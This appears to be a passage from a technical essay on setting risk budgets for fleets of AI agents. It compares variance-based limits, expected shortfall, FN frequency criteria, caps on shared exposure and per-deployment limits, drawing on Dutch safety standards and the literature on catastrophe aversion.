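With 1,000 sites, k = 3 and β = 0.03, C is 0.001, which matches the Dutch criterion for individual industrial installations. That criterion limits the yearly chance of an accident that kills ten or more people to 1 in 100,000, and of one that kills 100 or more to 1 in 10 million.

Each site's allowance shrinks in proportion to the number of sites only because the sites fail independently. If one cause triggered the accident at every site at once, the standard deviation would be An√P, and C would have to fall with the square of the number of sites. For 1,000 sites, that would lower C from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. Agents that all run on one model are closer to this shared-cause case than to independent failure.

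The rule has a defect when bad years are common. A fleet with either 0 or 200 failures a year, each equally likely, has a mean and standard deviation of 100, so it scores 100 + 3 × 100 = 400. A fleet with exactly 200 failures every year scores 200, because its standard deviation is zero. A limit of 300 would allow the second fleet and forbid the first, even though the first never has more failures than the second and has none half the time. This hardly matters for floods because they are rare, but routine AI failures may be common enough for it to matter.

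The standard deviation is also easy to get wrong. In the example, nearly all of it comes from the shared fault, and the operator has a 90% chance of going ten years without one. Someone who estimated from ten years without a fault would put the mean at about 50, the standard deviation at about 7 and the score at about 71, well below the 130 of the fleet without the fault. The rule also requires a finite variance, so it can't be applied to a pure power law with a tail index of 2 or below. That includes every index measured for the operational, cyber and blockchain losses above.

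### Expected shortfall

A limit on expected shortfall applies to the average loss in the worst years, so good years can't offset them. The operator has to know how often a shared fault occurs and how many deployments it affects, but doesn't have to choose a loss function.

Expected shortfall doesn't require a loss function, but it counts failures linearly within the worst 1% of years. Suppose the shared fault hits 50,000 deployments in one year out of 1,000 instead of 5,000 in one year out of 100. The average is still 100 failures, and the expected shortfall rises only from 5,050 to about 5,070, while the expected quadratic loss rises from about 2,576 to 25,000 units. Applying expected shortfall to the harm instead of the failures avoids this problem, but it requires the operator to choose a loss function.

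Expected shortfall responds more smoothly to changes in risk than a simpler budget measure, the number of failures that only 1% of years exceed. A shared fault with a 0.9% chance of occurring each year would barely affect the simpler measure, which would be about 73 failures for the fleet. If the chance were 1.1%, it would jump to about 5,040.

Dividing an expected-shortfall limit among the parts of a fleet is safe but too strict. The parts' expected shortfalls never add up to less than the whole fleet's, so the fleet meets its limit if every part meets its share. But a single deployment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing has an expected shortfall of 0.01 over its worst 1% of years. For a million such deployments, the sum is 10,000, while the fleet's actual expected shortfall is 127 if failures are independent. A regulator who enforced the limit one deployment at a time would therefore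 forbid nearly all of a fleet that meets the limit as a whole.

If the mean is infinite, so is the average of the worst 1%, and the rule gives no usable number.

### Frequency limits by accident size

The Dutch criterion for industrial sites is one of a family called FN criteria. An analyst plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people, and the curve must stay below a limit line, usually C/Nᵅ. The exponent α is unrelated to the tail index. The idea goes back to the early days of nuclear safety. *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion* (Momal, 2014) describes how F. R. Farmer's diagram of accident frequency and size already contained a form of risk aversion. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency (2009) saw European practice converging on a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year for major accidents with up to one death, and a hundredfold lower limit for consequences ten times bigger.

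If each failure in the two fleets represents one death, the shared fault counts as a single accident with 5,000 deaths. The independent fleet has 100 one-death accidents a year, so it just meets a line with C = 100. The shared-fault fleet has a 5,000-death accident once a century, so it would need C = 0.01 × 5,000² = 250,000.

TU Delft calls a line with an exponent of 1 "risk neutral", since ten times as many deaths must then be ten times as rare. Under such a line, the shared-fault fleet would pass a limit twice as strict as the independent fleet could meet, although both average 100 failures. The independent fleet still needs C = 100. The shared-fault fleet needs only C = 50, both for its roughly 50 small accidents a year and for its 0.01 yearly chance of a 5,000-failure accident (0.01 × 5,000 = 50).

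This happens because the criterion depends only on the one point where the curve comes closest to the line or exceeds it most. Evans and Verlander objected to this and also showed that FN criteria are inconsistent. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) restates their argument. Suppose one system has an accident every ten years on average that kills 10 people, and another has one every hundred years that kills 100. Under a line of 1/N, each is exactly at its limit. If a regulator assesses the two as one system and doubles the line, the combination reaches only 55% of its limit.

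An operator could exploit the inconsistency. If both accidents were 50% more frequent, each system would fail on its own, but together they would reach 82.5% of the limit and pass. Whether a fleet of AI agents meets an FN criterion could therefore depend on which deployments its operator reports together.

Even a line with an exponent of 2 only loosely limits expected quadratic loss. If every accident in a system kills N people and the system is exactly on the line, it adds C to the expected sum of squared deaths, because accidents occur with frequency C/N² and each contributes N². A system that touches the line at every size from 1 to a million deaths adds about 29 times as much and is equally acceptable under the rule. With no upper limit on size, the second system's accidents have a tail index of 2, so their expected squared size is infinite.

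An analyst can apply FN criteria even when the mean is infinite, because this only requires comparing frequencies with the line at each size, not calculating an average. A pure power law with a tail index below 2 will always cross a line with an exponent of 2 at some size. But it is hard to estimate the frequency of accidents that nobody has yet seen.

Dutch authorities also use the line less rigidly than the criticism suggests. TU Delft describes it as a reference point in a broader assessment. An authority must justify a risk above the line and also explain why a risk below it is acceptable. The line's inconsistency therefore does less damage than it would if the line were the only test.

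### Caps on shared exposure

A regulator can instead limit the number of deployments that any one fault can affect. This number is 1 in the independent fleet and 5,000 in the shared-fault fleet. Unlike the other rules here, this one needs no probability estimate. If the chance of the shared fault is 0.1% a year rather than 1%, the expected shortfall falls from 5,050 to about 570, but 5,000 deployments still depend on the same component. The operator can count them from an inventory of models, updates, credentials and tools.

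With a cap of 1,000 deployments, the operator of the shared-fault fleet could comply by dividing the 5,000 exposed deployments into five groups with independent faults. This would cut the expected quadratic loss to about 596 units. As with using several providers, this makes sense only if a fault in one group is survivable.

A cap doesn't account for how often faults happen, and it can't cover a dependence that is missing from the inventory. It also relies on a fault staying where it started. Nagaraj and Lee treat the exposed share as determined by configuration in their basic model, but note that this no longer holds once agents can persuade each other to take harmful actions. A deployment without the fault can then take part too.

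For harm that nobody can undo, Nagaraj and Lee set a limit ε on the probability of the event itself:

P(irreversible event) ≤ ε

They keep expected shortfall for reversible harm, where containment can offset some of the exposure. In their model, if g is the share of the fleet exposed to a common shock and c is the strength of prevention on a scale from 0 to 1, the part of the irreversible harm that the shock causes is proportional to

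g × (1 − c)

Halving the exposed share therefore helps as much as preventing half of the extra harmful actions among exposed agents. Detection doesn't appear in the formula because the model assumes it acts only after the harmful action is complete. That assumption is realistic for an agent that publishes stolen records, but less so for one that moves money through a bank that holds large payments for a day, though the authors would presumably call the delay a form of prevention.

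Both kinds of cap still work when the mean loss is infinite, because a probability never exceeds 1 and a count of deployments is always finite. But a small ε is very hard to verify. By Srivastava's formula, showing that the yearly chance of the event is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 years without one, so an operator would have to argue from the system's design instead.

Caps work best alongside a limit on expected loss, because each covers what the other leaves out. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and finds that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic assessment of other risks. One such guarantee is the safety goal "no single failure shall cause loss of life", quoted in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*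 (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). Touzet and colleagues want the same combination for AI, but note that the opacity of current models makes it difficult to guarantee their behaviour. A cap on shared exposure avoids some of this difficulty because it governs how operators connect the models rather than what the models will do.

### Limits for one deployment

Regulators often prefer to certify one system at a time. The limit for each system then has to depend on how many will be deployed, even if harm just adds up across systems. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing someone through a technical fault. A thousand of these cars cause an average of 0.01 deaths a year, and 10 million cause 100, although no driver's risk has changed. To keep the total constant, the permitted risk per car must be inversely proportional to the number of cars.

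With a convex loss and a shared cause, 1/N isn't enough. For N deployments with failure probability p and correlation rho, the quadratic loss function gives approximately

Expected loss ≈ (N²p² + Np + N²p × rho)/100

If failures are independent, the last term is zero and the first dominates in a large fleet. The first term depends only on Np, so cutting p in proportion to 1/N keeps the expected loss about constant. If rho is well above p and the fleet is large, the last term dominates and is about N²p × rho. Keeping it constant at a fixed rho requires p to fall as 1/N².

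The table uses a rho of 0.01.

| Deployments | Yearly chance of failure, p | Average failures | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 100,100 |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 | 10,000 |

In the second row, the operator runs ten times as many deployments, each ten times as reliable, so the average stays at 100 failures, but the expected loss is ten times as high. This happens because the quadratic loss depends on how many pairs of deployments fail together. The larger fleet has about a hundred times as many pairs, and the chance that both members of a pair fail is about p × rho, which falls only tenfold when p does, so the expected number of pairs that fail together rises about tenfold.

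How much rarer failures must become as a fleet grows depends on how harm increases with the number of failures. If harm grows as the 1.6th power of failures, as in part of Hallegatte's disaster simulations, failures must be about 40 times as rare per deployment in a fleet ten times larger. If harm levels off as failures increase, the required reduction is smaller.

A constant rho means that the shared fault hits the same share of the fleet as the fleet grows. An operator can prevent this by capping the number of deployments any fault can reach. With a cap of 5,000, the correlation falls as the fleet grows, and cutting p in proportion to 1/N is enough again. The cap must be a fixed number of deployments rather than a percentage, because a cap of 0.5% would let the fault reach 50,000 deployments in a fleet of 10 million.

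A certifier cannot learn N or rho by testing a single agent, so a per-deployment limit needs a condition. For example, the limit could lapse when the number of copies passes a stated level or when more copies come to depend on the same update.

### Should large accidents count extra?

A regulator might weight a large accident more than proportionally for two reasons. The first is that its consequences are disproportionately bad, as when hospitals fill up and patients die who would otherwise have lived. This is an empirical matter, and a convex loss function should represent it. The second is a value judgement, which evidence about consequences can't settle, that 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 deaths in separate accidents even if nothing else differs.

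A common way to express either reason is to make the social cost of N deaths proportional to N raised to a power above 1. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1984) draws on several empirical studies to argue against basing social cost on any function of the number of deaths. Part of the argument is that accidents signal future trouble, and the death toll is a poor measure of that signal. An AI incident that kills two people but exposes a flaw in a million deployments may matter more than one that kills 50 through a known, isolated mistake.

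Their argument counts against the quadratic loss as much as against FN lines. An analyst could partly answer it by estimating the consequences of the signal, such as emergency shutdowns or lost trust, and adding them to the harm. The loss would then depend on the kind of accident as well as its size.

Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) raises a different difficulty, that aversion to catastrophes conflicts with fairness. Suppose one death is expected between two people. If the first is certain to die and the second is safe, exactly one person dies. Giving each an independent 50% chance of dying seems fairer, but then there is a ¼ chance that nobody dies and a ¼ chance that both do. The expected number of deaths is the same, but the spread is larger. Anyone who prefers the fairer option, and judges outcomes only by the number of deaths, must therefore treat harm as concave in deaths,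 so that the second death adds less harm than the first, which is the reverse of catastrophe aversion.

Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) replied in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* by asking people to choose between prospects of this kind, and a majority preferred to avoid catastrophe. This doesn't show that their preference is a good one. Broome (1982), in *Equity in Risk Bearing*, argued that utility functions of the kind Keeney used are incompatible with valuing fairness, so we can't use fairness to decide what shape they should have. For example, tossing a coin to decide which of the two people dies is fairer than naming the victim in advance, but exactly one person dies either way, so any function of the number of deaths gives both methods the same value.

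The coin toss also removes the conflict, since it gives both people equal risks without any chance of two deaths. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* points out more generally that Keeney's result assumes independent risks and so has limited relevance to real catastrophes. It derives conditions under which more equal and more correlated risks make a situation more catastrophic. The reply seems decisive for AI fleets, because the number of people harmed together depends on shared causes and has little to do with how equally the risk is spread.

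Evans and Verlander leave room for both reasons, since a decision-maker can build any weight on large accidents into the harm function before taking its expected value. They object to rules that consider only one feature of the distribution. In *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, Ayres and Sandilya (1986) criticise expected utility as people usually practise it, because it limits the share of utility that they will give up to make a catastrophe less likely or less severe. It can therefore reject protection that requires only a small sacrifice. If ruin counts as zero utility and has a 1 in 1,000 chance, giving up more than 0.1% of utility to eliminate it is never worthwhile. Some would call this limit a defect and others would call it correct, but it depends on where the analyst sets the bottom of the utility scale. An analyst who thinks ruin is much worse can set it lower.

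Using both reasons in one budget can count the same thing twice. Suppose a loss function is quadratic because it already includes the effect of overloaded responders. If a regulator then applies a frequency limit that falls with the square of the harm, an accident with ten times as many failures does 100 times the harm and must be 10,000 times as rare. The regulator might want a limit that strict, but only if concentrated harm is worse for some further reason. Srivastava's framework has a rule that would help. It records any amount already in a direct loss estimate once, where it has a price, and has assessments of reputational or legal impact refer back to that entry. An analyst could treat aversion the same way by setting the consequences first and then stating any extra weight as a separate number that others can dispute.

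### The cost of an over-strict budget

A budget can also be too strict. *Three Conceptions of Quantified Societal Risk* (Stallen, Geerts and Vrijling, 1996) describes models of societal risk as ways to structure the distribution of potential social costs. These include the cost of reducing the risk and the value of land that people can't use. For AI, the equivalent of unused land is useful work that agents don't do.

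Dutch flood protection gives an idea of what such rules cost. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria* reports that the older standards were based largely on cost-benefit analysis and did not consider loss of life separately. A later thesis, *The Cost of Risk Aversion*, added people's risk preferences to the calculation. This lowered the optimal flood probabilities by about a factor of ten, at an extra cost of €37 per resident per year, or roughly €630 million a year for a population of 17 million. The result depended most on how people weight probabilities. Dutch taxpayers might reasonably pay that much for safer dikes, but they might hesitate if much of the stricter standard comes from misjudging small probabilities.

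In the AI example, suppose an operator must bring the shared-fault fleet's mean plus three standard deviations down to 130. If the operator can only shrink the fleet, it must remove 92% of the deployments, leaving 81,500. If harm is a plain sum, each remaining deployment is as harmful on average as before, and society has lost most of the benefit for only a proportional fall in harm. Reducing the fault's reach or frequency would usually be a better way to comply.

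If harm accelerates with fleet size, deploying too many systems and deploying too few are not equally serious mistakes. Suppose every deployment brings the same benefit and expected harm grows with the square of fleet size, as it does for the quadratic loss with a fixed correlation and failure rate. A fleet half the best size still gives 75% of the greatest possible net benefit, and one a tenth of the best size gives 19%. A fleet twice the best size gives no net benefit, and one three times the best size does net harm equal to three times the greatest possible net benefit. An operator who is unsure of the right size by a factor of two should therefore start with the smaller fleet, while one who suspects the limit is ten times too strict has good reason to pay for better estimates.
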